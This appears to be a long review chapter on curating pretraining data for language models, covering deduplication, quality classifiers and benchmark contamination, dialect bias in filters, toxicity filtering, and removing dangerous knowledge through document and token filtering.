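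### Deduplicating across web snapshots

FineWeb comes from 96 snapshots of the web taken by Common Crawl, a public archive. A page that stays online for years can appear in dozens of them. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated across all the snapshots, working from newest to oldest and deleting any page that matched one they had already kept. This cut 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion and removed up to 90% of the data in the oldest snapshots.

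A model trained on data deduplicated across all snapshots together did little better than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens, and scores rose to match those of a model trained on RefinedWeb, the comparison dataset.

To find out why, they looked at a snapshot from 2013. Deduplication across snapshots had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on the result and another on the kept text. The model trained on the *removed* text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

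Good pages became a smaller share of the dataset, though most of the removed pages presumably still had a copy in a newer snapshot. Suppose a good page appears in 50 snapshots, while 50 junk pages appear in one snapshot each. Before deduplication, half of these 100 documents are good. Deduplicating across snapshots leaves one good page and 50 junk pages, so the good share falls to about 2%. Deduplicating within each snapshot would keep all 100 documents, and the good share would stay at half.

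Penedo and colleagues also tried lighter ways of removing copies across snapshots, such as keeping one document per web address or one copy of each line. All of these methods lowered the scores. A shortage of text can't explain the drop, because even the smallest version had 2.9 trillion tokens and each model trained on only 350 billion.

However, much of the harm from keeping copies doesn't show up in such a short training run. A model that trains on 350 billion of 20 trillion tokens uses less than 2% of the data, so it trains on a page with 100 copies about 1.75 times on average, compared with 100 times if it used the whole collection. In a simulation by Penedo and colleagues, small samples of a heavily duplicated dataset likewise contained hardly any repeats. The experiments also measured only average scores on eight benchmarks, so they don't show how the extra copies affect performance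 on inputs unlike the training data.

### Bringing copies back

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) found a way to remove copies without losing the information they carry. For *FineWeb2*, a dataset covering more than 1,000 languages, they deduplicated each language across all snapshots but recorded how many documents had been in each cluster of duplicates. They then ran their quality filters and checked how often the filters rejected documents from clusters of each size.

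In French, the filters rejected pages with no copies and pages with very many copies at above-average rates. They rejected a smaller share of the pages in between, and most other languages checked showed a similar pattern. This is plausible because a useful page may stay online or get copied a moderate number of times, while much of the junk is never copied and automatic templates produce huge numbers of near-identical pages.

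The team then repeated documents according to these rejection rates, a step they call rehydration. The cluster size with the lowest rejection rate gets a weight of 10, so each document in those clusters appears ten times. Any size with a rejection rate above the overall average gets a weight of 1, and the others fall in between. For example, if the filters reject 60% of documents overall and 40% at the best cluster size, a size with a 50% rejection rate gets a weight of about 5.5.

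Rehydration generally improved average scores across the nine languages the team tested, including some in which deduplication alone had helped little. The filters aren't an independent measure of quality, but test models trained on clusters of different sizes gave closely matching results.

The team didn't test out-of-distribution performance, which this weighting could hurt. A page about a rare disease or a small village may have no copies. It would keep a weight of 1 while more widely copied pages rose to 10, so rare subjects would make up a smaller share of training.

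### Larger models and same-meaning text

Which documents count as copies may also depend on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) altered each of 1,000 web documents by swapping characters, dropping words, changing capitals or translating it. They calculated each version's gradient, the direction in which training on that text would change the model's weights. In weak models, the gradients depended mostly on surface features such as the language. In more capable models, a document and its translation had much more similar gradients than two unrelated documents did.

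Kazdan and colleagues express the consequence as an effective number of documents. If a dataset has n documents spread evenly over K meanings, and meaning accounts for a share ρ of the variation in gradients, then

effective number = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K).

With 10,000 documents and 1,000 meanings, a weak model with ρ = 0.1 gets the equivalent of about 5,000 independent documents, while a strong model with ρ = 0.9 gets only about 1,000.

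Larger models also train on larger datasets, where close matches are more common. In samples from 192 million already deduplicated documents, similarity between nearest neighbours rose faster than the earlier trend once the sample exceeded roughly 10 million documents. In machine-written text, this happened at about a tenth of that sample size.

The team could not train models large enough to test directly whether same-meaning text does harm. Instead, they used exact repeats, which they describe as a worst case, in models with 34 to 344 million parameters. Repeating documents from a limited pool barely affected the smallest models but raised loss more as models got larger. The team measured loss on held-out text from the same source, not performance on out-of-distribution text. This matters because many systems in use also receive misspelled, clipped and translated text. Training on such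 versions might help a smaller model handle that input, even if they have little effect on average loss.

### Harm from repetition

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from repeats more precisely. In each training run, 90% of the tokens were new and 10% came from a smaller pool of repeated documents. They varied the size of the pool, and so how often its documents were repeated, while keeping the total amount of training the same.

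The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. A few repeats of a large pool are close to fresh data, and a tiny pool repeated thousands of times contains little to memorise. Between these extremes, fitting the repeated documents does more harm to the model's ability to predict new text. For the largest model (344 million parameters), the worst case was a pool of 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times. That model's loss matched that of a model trained without repeats using 67% of the compute, although this figure depends on a curve fitted to only six models. The test again used held-out text from the same source.

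Uneven duplication can also harm classifiers by making them less accurate on the class that is copied less. Aghabagherloo, Abadi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Data Duplication on Deep Neural Network-Based Image Classifiers*, duplicated points in a simple two-class dataset, favouring one class. In one case, accuracy on the favoured class rose from 67% to 83%, while accuracy on the other fell from 85% to 61%. They also report that random duplicates lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10, but that result concerns deliberate attacks rather than natural changes in conditions.

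These results are compatible with FineWeb's. Chudnovsky and colleagues chose the repeated documents at random, so the number of copies was unrelated to quality and only the harm from repetition remained. On the web, the number of copies is related to quality, which favours FineWeb2's approach of deleting the copies, recording how many there were and then choosing how often to repeat each document.

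Ten repeats may still be too many for larger models. In Chudnovsky and colleagues' experiments, the most harmful number of repeats fell almost in proportion as model size increased. If that trend held, the most harmful number for a model ten times larger than their largest would be about 16. They warn against relying on the exact trend for very large models, and FineWeb2 repeats its better documents rather than random ones, so the ten and the 16 aren't directly comparable.

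## Does filtering web text for quality help benchmarks more than general ability?

Filtering web text for quality usually raises benchmark scores for a given amount of training, but there is much less evidence that it improves general ability. Some of the gain comes from keeping text that looks like exam questions, and this text can include the test questions themselves. Filters also remove more text from some dialects, places and subjects than from others, and few benchmarks would reveal that loss.

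### How a quality classifier works

Some filters are simple rules, but the strictest ones use a classifier that scores each page. To train it, developers need examples of good text, which they usually get in one of two ways. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of French and English language models, describes both. For DCLM-Baseline, developers chose two kinds of text they trusted, machine-written instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum that explains things in simple terms. For FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb, developers had a language model grade pages for their teaching value, then trained a smaller classifier to reproduce the grades.

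*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) analyses the method that starts from a trusted set. Developers turn each page into an embedding and train a classifier to tell trusted pages from ordinary web pages, using equal numbers of each. A page's score is the estimated probability that it came from the trusted set. The developers score the whole web collection and keep the top fraction, such as 5%.

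If the classifier were perfect, the score of a page x would be

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_good(x) is how common such a page is in the trusted set and p_web(x) is how common it is on the web. This depends only on the likelihood ratio r = p_good(x) / p_web(x), because s = r / (1 + r). A page can therefore score highly even if it is unusual in the trusted set, as long as it is much rarer on the web.

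In an invented example, the trusted set contains three kinds of page:

| Kind of page | Share of trusted set | Share of web | Likelihood ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with worked answers | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.95 |
| Encyclopaedia-style articles | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.75 |
| Everything else | 20% | 79% | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Filtering the web to its top 1% leaves only the questions with worked answers and removes every article, even though articles make up most of the trusted set.

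### Higher scores without a closer match

Classifier filters raise benchmark scores in other languages as well as English. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), a Llama-2-7B model trained further on Romanian pages with high educational scores did consistently better than one trained on unfiltered Romanian pages.

Nait Saada and colleagues found that filtered pages often don't resemble the trusted set, although that resemblance is the usual explanation for why filtering helps. They trained 350-million-parameter models on web text, using several trusted sets and varying how much of the web each filter kept. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. However, when the trusted set was mathematical web pages, accuracy dropped at the strictest settings, probably because the remaining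 text was too specialised.

They also measured how well each model predicted the trusted set. For every trusted set except ARC-Easy, the loss fell and then rose as the filter became stricter. With two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained without any filter.

To find out why, the researchers split one trusted set, KnowledgePile, into tenths by classifier score. Stricter filtering kept lowering the loss on the highest-scoring tenth but sharply raised it on the lowest-scoring tenth. As in the invented example, the filter favoured the part of the trusted set least like ordinary web text. That part was also closest to ARC-Easy, which explains how benchmark accuracy could rise while the model got worse at predicting the trusted set as a whole.

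Another method, importance sampling, chooses web pages so that their overall mix matches the trusted set. When the trusted set was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, importance sampling gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, but also lower benchmark accuracy.

The researchers also improved scores by using filtered web text as the trusted set for a second filter. They first selected the fifth of the web that scored highest against OpenOrca, which gave them enough text to train on without repetition. They then scored the web against this selection and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the first selection reached 50.1% accuracy, and one trained on the second reached 53.8%. Collecting more text like the trusted set is therefore not always the best way to raise a benchmark score.

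### Does clean text speed up learning?

Filtered text could still be better for general learning. If it taught a model language more efficiently, the model might predict messy text better than a model trained on that same messy text. Nait Saada and colleagues call a clean dataset "better data-conditioned" than a dirty one if, after the same amount of training,

loss on dirty text of the model trained on clean text ≤ loss on dirty text of the model trained on dirty text.

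Cleaner text can help because training in practice is far from perfect. Perfect training would rule out any real advantage of this kind, because no training text would then work better than the kind used in the test.

The researchers showed this by shuffling the words of some documents in web collections. Models trained on collections with fewer shuffled documents mostly predicted the collections with more shuffled documents better than models trained on those collections did. Models trained on no shuffled documents were an exception.

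When Nait Saada and colleagues ranked collections by classifier score instead, the pattern disappeared, and training on high-scoring text did not speed up the learning of lower-scoring text. They conclude that the score mostly reflects style or subject, and that this kind of filtering mainly aligns a model with its benchmarks. This is the most direct evidence that the gains are narrow, although the test measured how well models predict web text, not how well they do practical tasks.

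They still recommend quality filtering to remove bad text at scale, but they object to using it to isolate a tiny "golden" set, which would lack variety.

Godey and colleagues defined quality differently. They had a language model grade 500,000 pages on criteria such as accuracy, clarity, grammar and usefulness to a general audience, then trained their classifier on the grades. One of their 8-billion-parameter models averaged 68.1% on English benchmarks, below OLMo-2-7B (77.7%) and Llama-3.1-8B (76.6%). But another language model rated its continuations of recent scientific abstracts above those of both.

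It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the filter, because the models differed in many other ways and the judge was a language model, which may have biases about style. In an early comparison with equal amounts of training, FineWeb-Edu and the text that Godey and colleagues scored in the top tenth gave the best benchmark results of four datasets, ahead of unfiltered text. So their filter helped on benchmarks, and something else may explain why the finished models lagged behind.

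### How test questions get through the filter

Some of the benchmark gains may come from contamination, which means that the training data contains test questions or answers. A classifier trained on short questions with clear answers tends to score leaked benchmark questions highly because they have the same form.

Godey and colleagues tested this by mixing 35 benchmark items with 99,965 web pages from FineWeb and having four classifiers rank all 100,000 documents. Fifteen items came from MMLU, three each from anatomy, computer security, geography, moral scenarios and physics. Ten came from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and ten from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Each item was a separate document containing the question, any answer choices and the solution.

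The DCLM classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K item in its top 5%. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked benchmark items highly, but less consistently. Godey and colleagues trained their own classifier on grades that did not specifically reward teaching material or a question-and-answer format, and it did not seem to favour benchmark items much.

If a filter keeps the top 5% of the 100,000 documents, and all 25 leaked MMLU and GSM8K items are among the 5,000 that remain, the items' share of the collection rises from 0.025% to 0.5%. A model that trains on a fixed number of documents will then, on average, train on each leaked item twenty times as often, even though the filter doesn't add any copies.

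Godey and colleagues ran the experiment to explain a difference between two early generations of OLMo models. They searched the training data of both for the exact text of MMLU questions and found about 1% of the questions in OLMo-1's data and 24% in OLMo-2's. The developers had used the DCLM classifier to filter data for OLMo-2 but not for OLMo-1.

These percentages are rough because the search misses questions that websites have reformatted and counts generic wording, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", as a match. The two training sets also differ in more than their classifier, so the twentyfold figure shows how a filter could cause such an increase but doesn't prove that it caused this one.

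It is even harder to tell how much the leaked questions raised scores. OLMo-2-7B scored 6.2 points higher on the questions that appeared in its training data than on the others. But Godey and colleagues compared ten models, including some with different training data, and all ten scored 3.8 to 8.5 points higher on those questions. They caution that the questions may be easier, or that their subject matter may appear elsewhere in the training data. Other models may also have trained on copies from the same websites, so the comparison can't separate memorisation from ability.

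Godey and colleagues also deliberately mixed benchmark test sets into the last stage of training for some of their models. The MMLU score of the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 52.0% to 64.9%. When the share of test data rose from zero to 50%, the judge's ratings of the model's stories for coherence, style and originality each fell by about half a point on a five-point scale.

Contamination also raised scores on a benchmark that was not in the training data. On CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, accuracy rose from 39.4% to 56.3% when test data made up 16% of the training mix. Scores on three other unseen benchmarks changed by less than two points. Training on one benchmark's questions can apparently improve scores on another, even while the model's writing gets worse. A new multiple-choice test may therefore fail to reveal that a model is contaminated.

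### Training on the whole crawl

Mohri and colleagues went furthest in questioning the need for filters. In the experiment described in the first section, they compared an unfiltered pool of web text, which did best at high compute, with five filters:

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of text left |
|---|---|---|
| Common words | Pages with at least two occurrences of common English words | 50.4% |
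| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a language classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these three filters and similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

Only the last filter includes a quality classifier like those Nait Saada and colleagues studied. The others are mostly rules that remove obvious junk and text in other languages, so it is more surprising that the unfiltered pool eventually did better than those too.

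Only models with at least 330 million parameters reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered pool than with any of the five filters, and only after long training. The larger the model, the earlier this happened.

With larger pools, the unfiltered text needed more passes to overtake RefinedWeb. For a 1-billion-parameter model, it did so after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion or ten passes through 10 billion. For an 80-million-parameter model, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb with the smallest pool but not with the largest. A developer with more text therefore needs a larger model before dropping the filter helps.

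### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues then added two kinds of deliberately bad text to the unfiltered pool. The first was random sequences of 10,000 invented words, each three to eight letters long. The second was extra web documents with their words shuffled.

Both kinds hurt the smallest model, and the damage shrank as models grew. At 330 million parameters, models trained on the pool plus shuffled text overtook the model trained on the pool alone after about 11 billion training tokens, except for the one trained on eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text. That model had not done so by 100 billion tokens but was still improving.

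A shuffled page keeps some information because related words still appear together. If a page says that Paris is the capital of France, "Paris" and "France" remain close together after shuffling. The random strings contain no such information, and their effect mostly just shrank toward zero in larger models.

Even for the larger models, the shuffled text gave no advantage in predicting the first token of an ordinary document, because at that point a model cannot tell whether the text is shuffled. Mohri and colleagues regard this as a minor problem, since most uses involve more than a few tokens. But it shows that extra text can fail to help when the input gives too little context to tell good text from bad, and very short inputs are common in some applications.

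False statements are more dangerous than junk because they look like good text. Mohri and colleagues analyse this with a simple model in which the probability of an answer equals its share of the relevant training text. If P is the share of relevant text that gives the right answer before filtering, the share afterwards is

P / (P + (1 − P)ρ),

where ρ is the fraction of wrong text that the filter keeps divided by the fraction of right text that it keeps. Suppose a filter keeps 10% of the wrong text and 50% of the right text, so ρ is 0.2. If half the relevant text is right, filtering raises the share to 83%. If 95% is already right, it rises only to 99%.

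A filter makes the answer worse if it keeps a larger fraction of the wrong pages than of the right ones (ρ above 1). On a rare subject, a strict filter might keep 1% of the right pages and 2% of the wrong ones, which would lower the share of pages that are right from 95% to about 90%. A filter can therefore work well on average and still do harm on subjects where it removes nearly everything useful.

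To estimate how much of the relevant text is correct, the researchers searched the web crawl for pages about MMLU questions in four subjects and had a language model check them. Most pages neither supported nor contradicted the official answer. Of the rest, at least 92% supported it. This suggests that filtering could improve factual accuracy only slightly, but the check covered only subjects with distinctive keywords, where relevant pages were easy to find.

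### When would no filter be best?

Mohri and colleagues fitted a trend to these crossing points and estimated that an unfiltered crawl of 240 trillion tokens would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10^30 operations. They got similar answers whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the pool. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so using 10^30 operations for four passes through the whole crawl would mean training a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

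The largest pool in the experiments had 10 billion tokens, so the estimate extends the trend by a factor of 24,000. The whole crawl also contains more duplicates than a small sample does, and newer crawls contain more machine-written text. The models were all standard dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and were only pretrained. Any of these differences could move the crossing point.

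The test text was also cleaner than the training data. Mohri and colleagues measured loss on C4 and FineWeb-Edu, which are filtered web text, and on Cosmopedia, which is machine-written. This should have favoured the filtered datasets, so the result is more convincing in one respect. But the tests don't show whether training on unfiltered text helps with dialect, misspellings or unusual formats, where it seems most likely to help. The researchers also checked three question-answering benchmarks, where the trends were noisier but roughly the same.

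For now, the argument for filtering holds at a smaller, fixed compute budget. Mohri and colleagues themselves expect filters to remain important when compute is limited, which agrees with the earlier experiments on repeating filtered data. They cite a forecast that the largest training runs will reach 10^29 operations by 2030, a tenth of what they estimate is necessary.

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Leo Gao found that aggressive filtering made a language model worse at a wide range of tasks. He suggested that a quality score only approximates what developers want, and that selecting too strictly by that score eventually makes the model worse.

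### What filters remove

A single quality score can also miss useful pages. Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Value*, used three classifiers to sort Amazon's web collection into 200 quality levels. They then took pages from just below the top level and kept only those whose information stays useful for a long time, such as explanations of mathematical concepts. Models trained on these pages did better at maths and coding than models trained on the unfiltered top level.

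This second filter removes a different kind of page. News and opinion made up 88.9% of the most time-sensitive pages. Two of the five benchmarks tested maths, two tested coding and the fifth was MMLU, so losing knowledge about recent events would have had little effect on any of the scores.

When Varshney and colleagues removed pages tied to a particular place or culture, results improved in maths and coding but got slightly worse on MMLU. They attribute the drop to the loss of text on law, social science and regional history, subjects that MMLU includes and the other benchmarks don't.

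Developers can protect a subject once they know a filter is removing it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model for coding and reasoning, describes using separate curation methods for different domains to preserve valuable science, maths and code. Preserving technical text improves benchmark scores, but few benchmarks would show a gain from preserving local news or dialect.

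C4 excludes every page that contained a word from a block list, mostly of sexual terms. Dodge and colleagues reported in 2021 that this disproportionately removed African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found that the block list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that software had identified as African American Language.

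The same word list can also affect text about people from particular places. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined sentences that at least one of four word lists or toxicity filters had flagged. Of the sentences in this sample that mention Central Americans, the C4 list flagged 99.3%, while a toxicity classifier flagged only 8.1%. The sample left out sentences that no filter had flagged, so these figures don't show what share of all mentions of Central Americans the list would remove.

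Quality classifiers have similar biases, though the evidence is harder to interpret. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues found that filters trained on Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Deas and colleagues later compared how 16 language, toxicity and quality filters scored web pages in African American Language and in the English they associate with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language. Two of the other three had Wikipedia among their examples of good text, so using formal text as a reference doesn't always produce this bias.

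Strict educational filtering leaves very little African American Language. Using software, Deas and colleagues identified it in about 0.03% of FineWeb documents but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu documents, roughly one-thirtieth the share.

However, the software often mislabels documents. When native speakers checked a sample of C4 documents that it had labeled as African American Language, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or musicians' names. Documents with the highest confidence scores were the least likely to contain features of the dialect, and only 23% did. The comparison of 16 filters used documents with confidence scores of at least 80%, so some of the apparent bias against the dialect could come from filters correctly removing spam.

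Keeping every such page wouldn't solve the problem either. The native speakers judged that 51% of the C4 texts containing features of the dialect were unlikely to come from one of its speakers. Some were advertisements from companies imitating the dialect, and a model could learn a caricature from these. Transcripts of ordinary conversation would be better examples, but they are scarce online.

These audits count what filters remove, but they don't measure how much worse a model becomes at understanding the people who wrote the removed text. Mohri and colleagues' models would be well suited to testing this because they include matched sets trained with and without filters. Researchers could measure the models' loss on transcripts of African American speech and comparable transcripts of other speakers, and see whether models trained on the unfiltered pool overtake those trained on filtered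 pools earlier than they do on tidy web text.

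## Can a model handle harmful content it was never shown?

Filtering toxic text out of the training data makes a model produce less of it, but also makes the model worse at recognising it. Filtering looks more useful for dangerous technical knowledge, because a model that has read little about a subject does badly at it but can still learn to refuse questions about it. A curator therefore has to decide whether the model must recognise a kind of content or should be unable to produce it. For example, a forum's moderation tool has to recognise racist insults but doesn't need to know how to modify a virus.

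### Less toxic text, worse recognition

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each to measure the effects of common curation choices. For the toxicity experiments, they scored documents with the Perspective API, which rates from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be toxic (profane, explicit, insulting or threatening). They then trained models on only the documents that scored below a cut-off.

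To measure toxic output, they gave each model prompts meant to provoke it and had the Perspective API rate the continuations. To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model to spot hateful or offensive statements and tested it on new ones. The table gives changes relative to a model trained on all of C4, the collection of web text from earlier sections:

| Training text | Share of C4 kept | Recognition of toxicity | Toxic output |
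|---|---|---|---|
| Without the least toxic documents | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Toxicity scores up to 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Toxicity scores up to 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Strictest quality filter | 45.6% | +1.8% | +9.6% |

The strictest toxicity filter halved toxic output but also made the model worse at recognizing toxic text. Most of that loss was on DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult examples, where scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 on one test set and from 84.2 to 75.6 on another. Scores on the two other tests fell by less than two points, so a team that used only those would have missed most of the loss. Fine-tuning each model for the task didn't eliminate the difference in scores.

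This filter also removed 39% of the text, and losing that much text could alone have hurt recognition. But the quality filter, a classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia and books, removed 54%, and recognition improved slightly. The small gains in the table come from single training runs and are less certain than the large drop.

It is unclear why quality filtering increased toxic output. Part of the reason may be that books scored high on quality but also contained a lot of profanity and sexual content. However, removing the *highest*-quality documents increased toxic output by about as much.

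Longpre and colleagues also tested the block list that C4's creators had used, which lowered recognition by 1.8% and toxic output by 25.6%. A Perspective API cut-off of 0.5 removed slightly more text and lowered toxic output by 35.0%, with the same loss of recognition. Longpre's team recommends prioritizing recognition during pretraining, because developers can reduce toxic output later.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

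Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic training text makes that later step easier. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point steps.

Their explanation concerns how a model represents concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

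Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose that the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medical terms. Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity then also shifts them 0.8 units along the medical direction, which could spoil harmless text about medicine. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect would be a quarter as large.

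In a tiny model with four dimensions and twelve features, rare features were more entangled than common ones, and their entanglement fell as the researchers added examples of them. The researchers did not measure entanglement directly in the larger models, but trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activations of each attention head, one of the model's small processing units. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on C4 alone. The model trained with 4chan data also had more heads that were especially good at the task, which matters more because steering uses those heads.

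The next table compares models trained with and without 10% 4chan text. It gives their toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on one set of prompts, and their loss on ordinary web text, where lower loss is better. Steering shifts a model's activations away from toxicity as it generates text. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, with 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, with 4chan |
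|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Preference training | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model without treatment, but less toxic after each treatment. The result for preference training is the most convincing, because the 4chan model was less than half as toxic as the clean model at almost the same loss. Strong steering made the 4chan model the least toxic of all, but damaged its general language ability much more than the clean model's.

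Steered models became more toxic again when the 4chan share rose above 10%, though they stayed less toxic than the clean model. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share by experiment. They also tried to provoke harmful answers with 200 adversarial prompts. With strong steering, the prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, but with so few prompts this difference could be due to chance.

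The approach suits a company that controls how people use its model. If the weights are public, a user can remove the steering or the instruction, leaving a model that is more toxic than one trained on C4 alone.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its safeguards have to survive further training by other people. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could provide such a safeguard. They removed text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens.

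Their filter has two stages. A program first flags documents with at least two terms from a block list, and more than 90% of documents pass without further checks. A classifier then decides which flagged documents to remove. Running the filter took less than 1% of the compute used for training. In the strongest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the main training set.

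To measure what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues used a public exam that its creators had designed to be harmless, covering biology related to such threats. A model could score 46% on this four-option test by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed items that models could answer without reading the question. They also tested the models without showing the options, and the filtered models scored at about chance.

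The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much retraining as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

Scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not clearly fall. However, O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text could have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

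Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well on the filtered subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. This is a weakness for an open-weight model, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a closed model could take advantage of it by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material.

How well a filtered model resists retraining also depends on how resistance is measured. *DETER* (2026), which used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, found that its largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's loss. Also training the model against the removed text raised this to 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining. Loss on medical text may recover quickly because a model picks up the vocabulary and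 style, while answering exam questions requires specific facts. Still, the result is a reason not to treat resistance to retraining as a general property of filtered models.

### Removing words instead of documents

Dropping whole documents wastes harmless text. For example, a passing mention of salmonella may be the only medical content in an article about growing vegetables in water. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared removing such documents with removing only the relevant tokens. They also used medicine as a stand-in for harmful content, and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the field closest to medicine.

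The experiments tested two forms of token filtering. In the first, the model can read the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In the second, a placeholder also replaces those tokens, so the model never sees them.

In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering raised the loss on medical text by as much as document filtering did, while doing less harm to predictions of biology text. Rathi and Radford also calculated how much compute the filtering had in effect wasted on medicine:

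slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss.

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with the placeholder method. An unfiltered model could therefore match the placeholder-trained model's loss on medical text with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. The slowdown grew with model size. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored near chance. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but had no noticeable effect on other sciences or non-science subjects.

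The filtered models could still recognise medical text. A simple classifier using their activations separated medical tokens from others almost as well as one using an unfiltered model's activations, and the gap shrank as the models grew. Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The placeholder model refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

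Rathi and Radford attribute the apparent contradiction with the toxicity results to a difference between the tasks. Refusing medical questions only requires a model to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text consists largely of familiar words, so a model has to learn how their meaning changes with context. In support of this, the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removed both subjects would therefore struggle to make the model respond differently to each.

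### Which harmful content should a curator remove?

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar distinction between knowledge and propensities. A model can't easily reconstruct precise technical facts if it wasn't trained on the relatively few documents that contain them. A tendency to insult people or go along with a harmful request doesn't require such facts and can emerge from ordinary text.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from a wider set of studies. Filtering has worked for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for toxicity, refusal of harmful requests or narrower scientific topics. Details of the filter also seem to matter, since one study found filtering ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can work in cybersecurity,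 where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

People may disagree about what to remove even within a single subject. In the audit of word lists and toxicity filters from the previous section, Stranisci and colleagues found that the filters let through an advertisement for cannabis sweets that annotators had marked as harmful. But one annotator wanted to keep another disputed sentence because it gave health information to people with the condition it described.

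### Image generators

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, of which 9,000 tried to elicit unsafe pictures, and used software to judge the results:

| Unsafe share of about 8 million training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
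|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

With harmless prompts, about 1% of the images were unsafe whatever the training data, so ordinary use would not have revealed the difference. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality or how well the images matched their prompts.

The share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 26.2% of outputs were unsafe when the dataset held 1 million images and 20.6% when it held 7.9 million. Doubling the training time without changing the share made almost no difference.

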